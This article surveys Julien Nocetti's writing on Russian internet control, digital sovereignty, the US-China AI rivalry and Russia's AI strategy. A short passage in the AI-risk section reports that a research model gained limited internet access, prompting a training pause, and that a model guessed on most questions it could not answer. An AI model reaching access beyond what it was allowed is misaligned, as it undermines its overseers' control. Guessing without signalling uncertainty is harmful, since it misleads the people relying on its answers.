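# Julien Nocetti on the geopolitics of AI, digital sovereignty and Russia's technology strategy

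## Who is Julien Nocetti, and how did he come to write about AI?

Julien Nocetti is a French political scientist who studies how states compete over digital technology. He first studied Russia, particularly its government's internet policy, then moved on to the international politics of networks and data and, around 2019, to artificial intelligence (AI). He writes mainly in French, and the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a Paris think tank, has published most of his longer studies.

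### Career and method

Nocetti holds a doctorate in political science from the National Institute for Oriental Languages and Civilizations (INALCO) in Paris. According to Ifri's current biography, *Julien Nocetti*, he was a researcher in the institute's Russia centre from 2009 to 2019. He then taught international relations and strategic studies at the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy until 2023. He remains an associate researcher at Ifri, in both its Russia/Eurasia centre and its centre for the geopolitics of technology, and teaches technology diplomacy at Sciences Po in Paris. He is also an adviser on digital, cyber and technological affairs at the French foreign ministry's planning staff (CAPS). Ifri lists the CAPS post as current but gives no start date.

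Some pages about him are out of date. *Julien Nocetti*, a profile from GEODE, a Paris 8 University centre that studies the geopolitics of data, still describes him as a Saint-Cyr lecturer. He has also directed a chair in cyber risk governance at the Rennes School of Business, according to a biography from the forum Normandie pour la Paix. His newest article, on Silicon Valley and the lessons of the war in Ukraine, came out in 2026 in Ifri's journal, Politique étrangère. The journal's *3 questions à Julien Nocetti* (2026) introduces him by his two Ifri affiliations.

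Ifri is a foundation that relies largely on private donors and, as of 2026, has more than 90 partner companies and organisations. The French defence ministry's strategy directorate (DGRIS) also gave financial support to Nocetti's 2020 report on Russia and AI. His published views are his own, not the ministry's, but he now advises one of the governments whose technology policy he writes about. This is relevant to his recommendations for France and Europe.

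Nocetti works from Russian-language sources and interviews. *Contest and conquest* (2015), his article in the British journal *International Affairs*, draws on the newspapers *Kommersant*, *Vedomosti* and *Izvestia* and on interviews in Moscow between 2011 and 2013. His interviewees included a former deputy minister for telecommunications, an expert at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and representatives of the national domain-name registry. He also attended events where Russian officials set out their positions, including an annual forum on information security that a Moscow State University institute holds in Germany. This gave him a view of quarrels inside the Russian state that official documents do not show. But he leaves nearly all his interviewees anonymous, so others cannot check what they told him.

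### Why Moscow wants control of the network

Nocetti saw the direction of Russian policy early. In *Digital Kremlin* (April 2011), he described an effort to carve out a Russian part of the web, which would make subtle state regulation easier. He called this "russification" and noted that it tied private companies closely to state initiatives.

*Contest and conquest* gives his fullest account of Russia's motives, beginning with domestic politics. In 2011 the Russian leadership watched protesters in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya organise through Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. That December, and again around the presidential vote of March 2012, large crowds in Moscow and St Petersburg organised in much the same way. Alexei Navalny, then a lawyer and blogger, used online projects to expose corruption, and his phrase for the ruling party, "the party of crooks and thieves", spread online. The internet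 let citizens bypass government-controlled television. Russian leaders concluded that the West was using digital technology to topple governments where the opposition was too weak to do it alone.

This belief shaped the Russian vocabulary. American officials speak of cyber security, which means protecting machines and networks from intrusion, while Russian officials speak of information security, which also covers what people read and how it affects them. Nocetti sums up the Russian view in the slogan "content as threat". On this view, a critical article and a computer virus are both security threats, and a government needs protection from both.

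Russian officials also resented American power over the internet's infrastructure. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, then worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Russian officials often pointed out that ten of the 13 root servers, which the naming system depends on, were originally in the United States and the other three in allied countries. Moscow wanted governments to make decisions about the internet, preferably through the United Nations, instead of sharing them with companies, engineers and civil society groups. In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct to the UN General Assembly that described policy authority over the internet as a sovereign right of states. At a telecommunications conference in Dubai in December 2012, 89 countries signed new regulations that Russia had helped to shape, and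 55 did not.

Nocetti divided those involved in Russian internet policy into "doves", who saw the internet as a route to economic modernisation, and a security camp around the Security Council, the interior ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB). The doves included the engineers who had brought the internet to Russia, IT entrepreneurs and some younger diplomats. By 2015 the security camp had become more influential than the doves.

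He also offered a broader, less convincing explanation. He argued that the dispute was mainly between long-established states and newer ones that "do not yet feel safe in their sovereignty", rather than between liberal and authoritarian states, and he counted Russia, as a state formed in the 1990s, among the newer ones. But Estonia regained its independence when the Soviet Union collapsed, and by Nocetti's own account its president chaired an ICANN-affiliated panel that was part of the Western response to Russian and Chinese proposals. The evidence for his domestic explanation is stronger, because the wave of restrictive laws began just after the protests, once Vladimir Putin had returned to the presidency in May 2012. Later scholars have remembered him for that part of the argument. *Russia's great power imaginary and pursuit of digital multipolarity* lists him among writers who emphasise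 state security and social control, rather than those who see an ideological struggle between liberal and illiberal governments.

### The sovereign internet law

Russia's first internet controls dealt with content, as Nocetti recounted in *Russia's 'dictatorship-of-the-law' approach to internet policy*, published in November 2015. A register of banned websites took effect in November 2012, at first covering child pornography and material promoting drugs or suicide. Amendments in February 2014 let the authorities block sites for inciting riots or extremism before any court had ruled. From September 2015 another law restricted the storage of Russian citizens' personal data on foreign servers. The title borrows a slogan from Putin's early presidency, which Nocetti used to describe arbitrary rule behind a front of new legislation. He expected the economy to suffer most, since half of Russia's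 output came from services that rely heavily on data.

Russian deputies introduced a bill in December 2018 to ensure that the country could isolate its internet in a security incident, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In June 2019 Nocetti told a French regional newspaper that Russia was tightening its hold on content and had begun to do the same with infrastructure (Lahire, 2019, *Internet est entré dans une logique géopolitique*).

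The law came into force on 1 November 2019. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory sets out its main requirements:

- The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, gains control over the routes that internet traffic takes.
- Internet providers must connect to one another at exchange points that Roskomnadzor has approved and entered in a register. Those exchange points must turn away providers without approval.
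- Providers must install equipment for deep packet inspection, which the government supplies free of charge.

Data crosses the internet in small packets, and a basic router needs only the address on each one. Deep packet inspection examines each packet more closely to identify the service or application it belongs to, and can then slow, divert or drop it. Under the sovereign internet law, the devices that do this form one centralised system, so the state no longer has to depend on each provider to carry out a blocking order.

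Early reports disagreed about whether any of this worked. According to The Moscow Times (2019), the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* wrote that users had got around the filters in the first trials, in the Urals, while an IT industry source told the Interfax news agency that the tests had succeeded. In March 2022, just after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the French researcher Kevin Limonier judged in Le Rubicon that Russia could not yet disconnect from the global internet. He attributed this to the country's history, its geography and the way its network had grown.

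### How the platforms came under control

Unlike most of Europe, Russia has large internet companies of its own, and the state needed their cooperation. It used several methods to get it, starting well before the 2019 law. At the end of 2009 the search company Yandex sold a "golden share", a single share with special rights, to the state-owned bank Sberbank for one euro. According to the magazine New Eastern Europe (2025), the Kremlin has had a say over Yandex's business deals and algorithms since that sale. Public pressure followed in April 2014, when Putin called the internet a "CIA project" and, as Nocetti recounted, questioned why Yandex was registered in the Netherlands.

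*The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), a study from the Warsaw research centre OSW, names the Kovalchuk brothers, associates of Putin, as the controllers of VK, which owns Russia's largest social network, VKontakte. VK's chief executive, Vladimir Kiriyenko, is the son of an influential Kremlin official, according to The Bell's *Kremlin push to increase control over the internet*.

The state then weakened VK's foreign rivals. It began slowing YouTube on computers and televisions in September 2024 and on phones that December. By February 2025 YouTube's traffic in Russia had fallen by 80%, according to OSW, and VKontakte had overtaken it in monthly users. The VK holding still lost nearly 95 billion roubles in 2024, almost three times its loss of the year before. The government nevertheless gave VK the job of building Max, a "national" messaging app modelled on China's WeChat, and since September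 2025 sellers have had to pre-install it on every new phone, tablet, computer and smart television. In his November 2015 article, Nocetti had already quoted the then head of Roskomnadzor asking for a national messaging service that would reflect Russian identity.

### The programme in 2026

The authorities now block WhatsApp and Telegram, long the country's most popular messaging apps. Ynetnews' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) reported in June that people reach them through virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a connection and disguise where it leads. In July, the major mobile carriers agreed to stop charging for data used by the state-backed messenger Max, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). Mobile internet also fails across whole regions. *Map shows scale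 of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. The figure comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider with a commercial interest in the subject, but OSW had already found such shutdowns to be routine in 2025. Officials usually justify them as protection against Ukrainian drones. During some shutdowns, only a "whitelist" of approved sites stays reachable, even with a VPN. The budget for the next three years includes a record sum of nearly 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). Even so, VPNs still work well enough to trouble the government. Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs* reports that in late October the digital ministry was considering whether to send all foreign traffic through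 the filtering equipment. That would come close to the separation that the 2019 law prepared for, but Russia has not yet taken the step.

### Two meanings of digital sovereignty

Russian officials describe all this as a drive for "digital sovereignty", a phrase that French and EU politicians use with a different meaning. In general, the term means the ability of a state, or of the EU, to make its own decisions about its networks, data and digital technology.

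In Russia, "digital sovereignty" mainly means state control. Nocetti reported in 2015 that the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov had complained that Russian security agencies could not control foreign messaging services or get at their users' data. In Europe, the term mainly means less dependence on foreign suppliers. Nocetti described the European worry in 2015 as a "perceived dependence upon U.S. technologies and services", a concern that grew after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013.

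The two senses overlap in practice. A rule that keeps data inside the country can protect citizens' privacy, shelter local companies from competition or help the police read messages, and Nocetti thought Russia had all three motives. Russia also worries, as Europe does, about depending on foreign technology. In 2015 foreign operating systems ran more than 95% of its mobile devices, and the government hoped to halve that share by 2025. European governments have also tightened their control of online content in response to terrorist attacks. Nocetti even wrote of an "objective convergence" between states, authoritarian or not, that feared losing their powers to digital technology. That fairly describes some of the tools but fits the purposes much less well, since European governments that want fewer American suppliers are not proposing to switch off mobile internet across whole regions.

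### From the internet to AI

According to GEODE, Nocetti began working on Russia's internet in 2010 and on global internet diplomacy in 2012. He later took up 5G mobile networks and AI, including the role of American and Chinese technology companies in both. He kept asking much the same questions about who owns the infrastructure, who writes the rules, and what a government can do when a foreign company does both.

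An early sign of Nocetti's new interest in AI is *Intelligence artificielle et diplomatie du numérique* (Nocetti, 2019), an April 2019 podcast for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. In it he treated AI as a problem of diplomacy. He described the subject as fashionable but hard to handle in international politics, because the technology was so varied and was developing faster than the internet had. He asked what form of international governance might suit AI and how states could regulate its military uses, such as autonomous weapons. The Policy Center was already announcing his first full-length study of AI in world politics, which Ifri published later that year.

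## What does he think AI changes in world politics?

Ifri published Nocetti's main study of AI and world politics, *Intelligence artificielle et politique internationale*, in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. He argues that AI will shift power between countries mainly through who adopts it and who controls its inputs, and that the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

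### A set of applications

Nocetti treats AI as a collection of practical applications, such as facial recognition, language processing, computer vision and self-driving cars, and complains that commentators had turned it into a single thing. The applications' common feature is speed. Some give human decision-makers crucial information very quickly, and others let machines do work that people used to do. He calls AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine and unlike a missile or a submarine. Governments will therefore struggle to separate its civilian uses from its military ones, as they already struggle to do with drones.

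These applications depend on five inputs, which he compares to parts of the body: data is the plasma, algorithms are the spinal cord, 5G mobile networks are the oxygen, computing power is the cells and semiconductors (chips) are the brain. States compete over all five, so disputes over Huawei's network equipment or chip exports are also disputes about AI. 5G has mattered less than he expected, because the leading models run in data centres, while chips have become the main point of pressure. He had recognised the importance of chips by 2022, when he told the French defence website Opexnews that much of the American effort against China went into trying to cut off its supply of the most advanced ones (*L’IA doit être considérée comme une série d’applications d’aide à la décision*).

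His most original claim is that differences in how far countries adopt AI will fuel rivalry more than the technology's growing sophistication. He adds that using AI matters more than possessing it. He also expects AI both to equalise power and to widen existing gaps. Anyone with a smartphone can now make a fake video, for instance, which gives small groups a means of influence that once required a state. But automation threatens cheap labour, the main economic advantage of many poorer countries, because companies could move robotised factories closer to their customers. The geographer Pierre Beckouche still found a wide gap six years later, writing in *L’IA nous amène à une nouvelle géopolitique bipolaire* (2025) that Africa has 17% of the world's population but produces less than 1% of its AI.

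Nocetti states the adoption argument in only a few sentences. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, has since developed it in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, who put new machine tools to work in one industry after another. Ding thinks China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it, which would favour the United States.

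Nocetti and Ding both treat skills as central. Nocetti calls training a strategic weapon for states, but he gives much of his attention to the "race for talent", the contest for a small number of top experts. Ding thinks a broad base of competent engineers matters more. Ding also says one would have to measure how widely the technology is used. Nocetti's figures count companies that make AI and factories that make chips, and give little indication of how many hospitals, ministries or small firms use either.

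### The Sino-American duopoly

Nocetti cites those figures as evidence of what he calls a Sino-American duopoly. He traces China's part in it to 2014, when Premier Li Keqiang publicly backed venture capital and start-ups in AI. The "Made in China 2025" plan followed a year later to reduce dependence on foreign technology. In March 2016 a program from Google DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which set off an "AI fever" in China. Nocetti compares the shock to the one Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

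China answered in 2017 with a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Nocetti says the plan had $148 billion behind it, which appears to be a mistake. The text China's State Council issued that July contains no such budget. It sets a target for the country's core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan, then about $148 billion, by 2030. That target doesn't commit the government to spending that amount.

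He also thought China had an advantage in data. It had 802 million internet users in 2018 and few scruples about collecting information on them, which made it a "Saudi Arabia of data". American companies have since used this argument themselves. Beckouche recounts that OpenAI, which had an obvious commercial interest, warned in 2025 that the AI race would be effectively lost if Chinese developers had unlimited data while American ones could not train on copyrighted works.

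Nocetti's figures for the duopoly are these:

- About 4,500 companies worldwide worked in AI, half of them in the United States and a third in China.
- The United States and its allies (South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and European countries) made nearly 79% of the world's chips in 2017, and China 15%.
- The two countries would take 70% of the economic gains from AI by 2030, according to a forecast by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers.

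The first figure has no source in the study, and it gives a ten-person start-up the same weight as Google. The second does not fit the word "duopoly" well, because much of that 79% came from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so neither of the two leaders controlled the industry on which both depended. Private investment in AI is a better measure. Beckouche cites Stanford University figures that put it at $336 billion in the United States, $104 billion in China and $50 billion in western Europe between 2013 and 2023. China was clearly second, but it was further behind the United States than it was ahead of western Europe.

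Nocetti added that the United States and China, though rivals, needed each other, which he thought people rarely noticed. The Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent had research laboratories in Silicon Valley and Seattle. Google worked with Tsinghua and Fudan universities, and Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft all had research centres in China. He expected these ties to weaken. He wrote that protectionism would break up global supply chains and encourage "AI nationalism", the British investor Ian Hogarth's term for governments treating AI as a national asset to build and protect at home. This was a good forecast. By 2025, according to Beckouche, American funds could no longer invest in Chinese chip or quantum computing companies, and Huawei was developing its own AI processors because Washington had banned sales of Nvidia's newest ones to China.

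### Is China's rise inevitable?

Nocetti described China's ambitions at length but warned readers not to treat its rise as unstoppable. He thought Chinese leaders were happy to encourage that impression at a time when Western countries had lost confidence in themselves. Government departments presented a united front but fought over AI funding. Earlier plans for cars and chips had not given China control of either industry. Chinese companies had also used their AI mostly at home, whereas the country's makers of phones and network equipment had expanded across the world.

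The comparison with cars is now the weakest, because China became the world's largest car exporter in 2023. The comparison with chips has held up better, partly because of the American restrictions.

The claim about domestic use was already doubtful in 2019, since Nocetti reports a few pages earlier that Huawei alone supplied surveillance technology to more than 50 countries. It is now out of date. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made these models famous. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and in November Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for a model of South-East Asian languages. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is still Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*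 (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka puts it about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

If use matters more than possession, as Nocetti argues, a country that gives its AI models away may gain influence even if its rival's models are slightly better. But a downloaded model gives its maker less control than a telephone network does, because users can keep running the model without the maker's consent.

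### Companies, workers and governments

Nocetti also expected AI to strengthen the "winner takes all" pattern of the digital economy and to concentrate wealth more than ever before in a few American and Chinese firms. Investors, shareholders and innovators would gain, while workers who lost their jobs or had to compete with machines would become poorer. Many governments would come to see the largest companies as a threat to their sovereignty.

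He thought even the American government had limited power over its own companies. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a $15 million contract to analyse drone footage and make American strikes more accurate. Google gave way two months later. Nocetti concluded that the government could do little more than offer companies incentives, such as large defence contracts and tax exemptions.

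Authoritarian governments had fewer such problems. Nocetti writes that AI breaks the link Western countries had long assumed between innovation and democracy, because facial recognition and similar tools give these governments new ways to consolidate power. China was the most complete example. But European cities were buying some of the same surveillance systems, and he holds the large technology companies responsible for part of the threat to individual freedom, so he does not accept that the world simply divides into digital autocracies and liberal democracies.

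### The arms race

Nocetti says that an "arms race", a phrase he puts in quotation marks, appears to be taking shape, as the United States and China have spent billions on autonomous drones, missiles and other weapons. He reports two objections. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz expects several races, since the technology changes quickly and states depend on private companies for it. Researchers he interviewed in Brussels and London said that Western officials had come to treat the race as almost self-evident, and that this drew attention away from what AI would do to societies. Nocetti does not choose between the objections, but he thinks AI will worsen the "security dilemma" between Washington and Beijing, in which each side arms for its own protection and so alarms the other.

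He expects speed to matter most on the battlefield. A French military official told him that the blitzkrieg of the future would overwhelm an opponent with more decisions and actions per second than it could handle. But he wrote, following an article by the researcher Margarita Konaev, that faster combat would not mean shorter wars. The war in Ukraine, now in its fifth year, supports this.

In his 2022 interview with Opexnews, Nocetti distinguished AI that supports intelligence and command from AI that acts directly, in cyber operations or in firing weapons. He said only the great powers could afford the second kind. In Ukraine, he saw a marked change in the use of technology but no fundamental break. He said AI had proved most useful for analysing satellite images and other open sources, which let even the general public follow Russian troop movements. He thought battlefields where killer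 robots had replaced people were still a long way off.

Later events have narrowed that distance. On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026). In June a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Human operators can steer robots remotely, so the assault Zelensky described may not have been autonomous, and the second report comes from a man who makes drones. Still, Nocetti had confined such weapons to the great powers, and Ukraine is not one of them.

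Most military AI still fits his description of a decision aid. AFP's *Questions over AI capability as tech guides Iran strikes* (2026) reported in March that AI had been used as never before to sift intelligence and select targets in the fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran. But "aid" suggests that a person still makes the decision, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs the Ifri technology centre to which Nocetti belongs, doubts this. In the summary of her article in Politique étrangère's *Sommaire* (2026), she describes a combatant whose will is reduced to approving what a system proposes, and warns that people could soon lose control of whole parts of military operations. Nocetti's distinction between supporting and acting is little help in understanding an officer who has seconds to approve a long list of targets.

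### Who should write the rules?

Nocetti expected AI, like the internet, to be governed by several bodies rather than a single world authority. Different bodies would handle the certification of algorithms, freedom of expression, physical infrastructure and the future of war. He wanted governments, companies and civil society to share the work, but warned against arrangements in which everyone takes part while the largest companies make the decisions. He also thought Western countries would have less say over AI than they had over the internet, whose technical standards came mainly from Americans.

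The warning about companies was sound. Beckouche reports that in 2022 Huawei employees headed the Irish and Austrian delegations on the International Organization for Standardization's AI committee, and Microsoft employees headed the British and German ones. He adds that the many AI summits since 2021 have produced few shared rules and barely touched military uses.

In 2019 the most developed negotiations concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Scientists and entrepreneurs including Stephen Hawking, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk had called for a ban in an open letter in 2015. At the UN talks, France and Germany wanted to consider only fully autonomous systems, while American diplomats preferred to discuss mine clearance and help with decisions. According to Nocetti, who relies on the newspaper *Kommersant*, Russia worked intensely with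 the United States to keep supporters of a ban from getting a UN mandate in September 2018, and succeeded. Both countries firmly opposed any ban or moratorium. The talks run by consensus, so a few determined states can hold up the rest.

Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, after 13 years of discussion. Governments did not decide whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, so the two countries Nocetti identified in 2019 remain the main obstacles to a treaty.

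### His position on AI risk

Nocetti set aside two readings of AI, one near-apocalyptic and the other full of promises of a better world. He thought fear had focused public debate on mass unemployment and killer robots, and had fed hype that misrepresented a technology still "riddled with imperfections and biases".

Nocetti says little about whether advanced AI might itself turn harmful. He writes that people often raise the possibility in connection with driverless cars, autonomous weapons, high-frequency trading and household robots. They usually mean only that malicious AI is something to bear in mind for an ill-defined future, in which AI would be far more capable and autonomous than it was in 2019. He mentions Elon Musk's and Henry Kissinger's warnings as examples of how people talk about AI, but does not assess them or analyse how humans might lose control of an advanced system. He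 does not dismiss the long term, however, since he concludes that people probably overestimate AI's effects in the short run and underestimate them later on.

His word "malicious" does not cover the main concern of many AI safety researchers, which is that a capable system could, without any ill will, pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

That future is much less remote now. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The company had just paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Nocetti's remark about flaws remains partly true. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis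 found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In 2019 such flaws were a reason to think that dangerous AI was far away, but they no longer are, because models that make these errors can now also do research-level mathematics.

Nocetti's colleagues wrote Ifri's later studies in this area. Benjamin Pajot's *Les risques de l’IA* (2024) is about how people talk about AI risk, and de Roucy-Rochegonde's *Promesses artificielles ou régulation réelle* (2025) covers global governance.

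### What has changed in his view since 2019

His view of AI had changed little by 2022, when he told Opexnews that the expectations of 2017 to 2019 had been excessive and that observers had since become more balanced. His view of technology companies has changed more. In 2019 he wondered whether Western governments and "their" technology companies might drift apart, to the benefit of hostile powers. In the United States, the two have instead grown closer. Beckouche notes that the largest companies and President Donald Trump agree on the need for looser AI rules to resist China. On Bluesky in autumn 2025, Nocetti wrote of the American technology industry's "allegiance" to federal power, which he attributed to commercial opportunism and a lasting ideological shift.

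At about the same time, he discussed the militarisation of AI and the rise of technology giants as geopolitical actors on *Propagations*, a French podcast hosted by Guillaume Ledit. In his latest article, *Silicon Valley and War*, Nocetti (2026) argues that large technology companies have become decisive actors in war, above all in Ukraine. They carry a significant share of wartime communications, shape what societies read and see, and present themselves as providers of security. This calls into question how freely states can decide and act.

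According to Beckouche, Elon Musk gave Ukraine free access to his satellite network Starlink but denied service within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, to prevent an attack on a Russian naval base. A businessman thus limited the operations of an army at war, whereas in 2018 Google's employees had made their company withdraw from a minor military contract. The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2026) also writes, in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, that large companies are gaining unprecedented power over states through AI.

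In 2019 Nocetti wanted these companies to help write the rules, as long as they did not dominate. He now asks whether governments need a new framework to tie the companies' economic power and social role to political responsibility.

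## Why did he call Russia an outsider in AI, and is it still one?

In a speech to Russian students on 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin predicted that the country leading in AI would rule the world. In *The Outsider*, Nocetti (2020) read this as a message about China. Beijing had published its national AI plan two months earlier, and he thought Putin wanted to position Russia in relation to it. His only evidence for this is the timing. He also offers a simpler explanation, that Putin knew Russia was behind and wanted to hurry people along. This fits better with a 2019 television interview in which Putin said that Russian civilisation had no future without AI.

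Nocetti wrote the study in French, where *outsider* means a competitor with little chance of winning, so the title presents Russia as competing in AI but well behind the United States and China. He argued that Russia could not overcome its weaknesses without moving away from state direction and a "fortress mentality". Its leaders instead meant to keep niches of expertise that they could use for foreign policy, control of their own population and the armed forces. By this definition, Russia is still an outsider in 2026, though the war in Ukraine has made the military niche much more important.

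### A strategy written by a bank

Putin signed Russia's first national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which is 52% state-owned, had written the draft. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, wrote in *Sneak Preview* (2019) that Putin gave the bank this task in May that year, and that the draft concentrated on science, universities and healthcare. The final text includes national security as a goal but doesn't mention military uses. Nocetti thought this omission was important, because the defence sector dominated Russian AI research and stood to gain from the strategy's plans for training and finance.

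He also saw the strategy as proof that the state played the leading role. The federal budget paid for 67% of Russian research and development in 2018, while private sources paid for 77% in the United States and 79% in China. These figures cover all research, of which AI is a small part. Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko, writing for the think tank Carnegie in 2020, expected large companies to lead. Sberbank, Yandex, the internet company Mail.ru and the oil company Gazprom Neft had just formed an alliance to promote Russian AI. The two views differ less than they seem to, since the state controls both Sberbank and Gazprom Neft.

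Nocetti wrongly wrote that the presidential decree raised the AI budget from $1.3 billion to $6.1 billion. The decree contains no budget figure, according to *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), a full translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The decree lists possible sources of money and requires the government to provide for funding in each year's budget. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Russian AI Policies* (2022) explains that later policies supplied the funding and named the recipients. The lower figure may come from a road map that Sberbank drafted for the government. It proposed spending 244 billion roubles by 2024, including 91 billion (then worth between $1.2 billion and $1.4 billion) from the federal budget. The source of the higher figure is unclear. *The Outsider* also repeats the mistaken $148 billion budget for China's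 plan, so its comparisons of state spending are unreliable.

He also misread a clause on data. He thought it gave the Russian authorities priority access to public datasets, whereas the US government opens its data to developers. The decree gives priority to "Russian public authorities and organizations", so Russian developers were to benefit too.

In February 2024 Putin approved a revised strategy that included the numerical targets the first strategy had left to a later action plan. *How AI is developing in Russia*, an article on the state-funded website Gateway to Russia, gives several. By 2030 AI should contribute 11.2 trillion roubles to Russia's GDP, up from 0.2 trillion in 2022, and investment in it should rise from 123 billion roubles to 850 billion. The share of economic sectors ready to use AI should rise from 12% to 95%.

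Markotkin and Chernenko had cited Microsoft research that ranked Russia first among the countries it studied for active use of AI in business, at 30% of companies. The government's own starting figure of 12% is much lower, though the two measures differ. Nocetti puts using AI above possessing it, and by that test slow adoption is a worse problem for Russia than the lack of a leading model.

### People and chips

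Russia's main asset was its mathematicians and programmers. The Soviet Union had its own tradition of AI research, and in the 1980s the work of the mathematician Dmitry Pospelov led to more than 300 systems for tasks such as diagnostics and maintenance. The field declined in the 1990s, but teaching continued.

Keeping the graduates was harder. Emigration sped up after 2012 and peaked between 2014 and 2017. In a 2018 survey, 57% of Russians under 30 said they would like to work abroad, and a Russian developer earned on average a quarter of an American salary. Nocetti also described an "internal brain drain", in which Huawei, Samsung and other foreign companies hired Russian specialists inside Russia. The authorities tolerated this because the specialists would otherwise have left the country.

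The invasion of Ukraine made the problem much worse. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not returned. Nvidia closed its Russian operations and Microsoft sharply cut its own, removing some of the employers that had kept specialists in the country.

Russia was weaker still in chips. It made 0.44% of the world's supply in 2009 and never more than 3% in the following decade. Even its most prominent projects relied on imports. Sberbank's supercomputer, the 29th most powerful in the world in 2019, was a joint project with Nvidia. The 2019 strategy still required Russian processors to match foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency by 2024.

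After the invasion, the United States and its allies banned exports of advanced chips to Russia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers. In World Finance's *Russia’s other AI war* (2026), Bendett says that any Russian equivalents of foreign hardware are already outdated. Russia gets its more sophisticated parts from smugglers or from China. *Comment la Russie contourne-t-elle les sanctions ?*, an Ifri podcast from November 2026, argues more broadly that getting around sanctions keeps goods coming but slowly wears down the economy.

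Bendett and Nocetti agree that hardware is a problem but differ on talent. Bendett still counts Russia's talent as a strength and traces the hardware problem to the early Cold War. Nocetti thought Russia was losing talent almost as fast as it trained it. The latest reports partly support both views. Annita Niaka (2026), in *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος*, an article for a Greek business site, lists limited access to chips, departing specialists and high military spending as the main obstacles to Russian AI. Nocetti had named the first two in 2020.

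### Data and its owners

Russia has its own search engine and social networks, which limit how much data American and Chinese companies can collect there. Nocetti saw that this protection also had a drawback, because a country with a shrinking population and few data exchanges with the rest of the world produces relatively little data for training AI.

Powerful owners also kept existing data separate. Following the researcher Alexandra Prokopenko, he argued that the main oligarchs were working to prevent a single data market because each hoped to own a whole sector's data. The Rotenberg family, for instance, wanted transport data, while state companies such as Rostec and Rostelecom competed over health and education. A developer who needed several kinds of data would have had to negotiate with several of the country's best-connected people.

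Bendett thinks isolation now does more harm than good. He says the government is probably "shooting themselves in the foot" by blocking foreign services, because Russia's technology sector is small and its developers need foreign applications, databases and algorithms. His argument is the stronger one for 2026, because Russian developers had both a protected home market and access to foreign tools in 2020, but the state has since taken away much of that access.

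### Russia's own models

Nocetti wrote before large language models became the centre of the industry, and Russia has done better with them than his list of weaknesses might suggest. Sberbank has GigaChat and Yandex has YandexGPT. Reuters' *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025) reports the view of Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, that Russia is one of seven countries with home-grown AI. (He likes nuclear comparisons, and in 2019 had called AI "nuclear fuel" for Russia's future.)

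In the same interview, as The Kathmandu Post (2025) printed it, Vedyakhin put the United States and China six to nine months ahead of Russia. He expected the gap to grow because sanctions limit Russia's computing power. He also rated a preview of Sberbank's newest model as equal to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out three months earlier. The two estimates do not fit together well, and Vedyakhin has an interest in promoting Sberbank's model. His admission that Russia will fall further behind is more believable because it does not help him promote the model.

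Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said the bank would invest 350 billion roubles (about $4.6 billion) in AI in 2026, up from 150 billion roubles in 2025 (Interfax, *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026*, 2025). That one-year total is more than the whole road map had proposed for the period to 2024, but it is still a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies spend on data centres.

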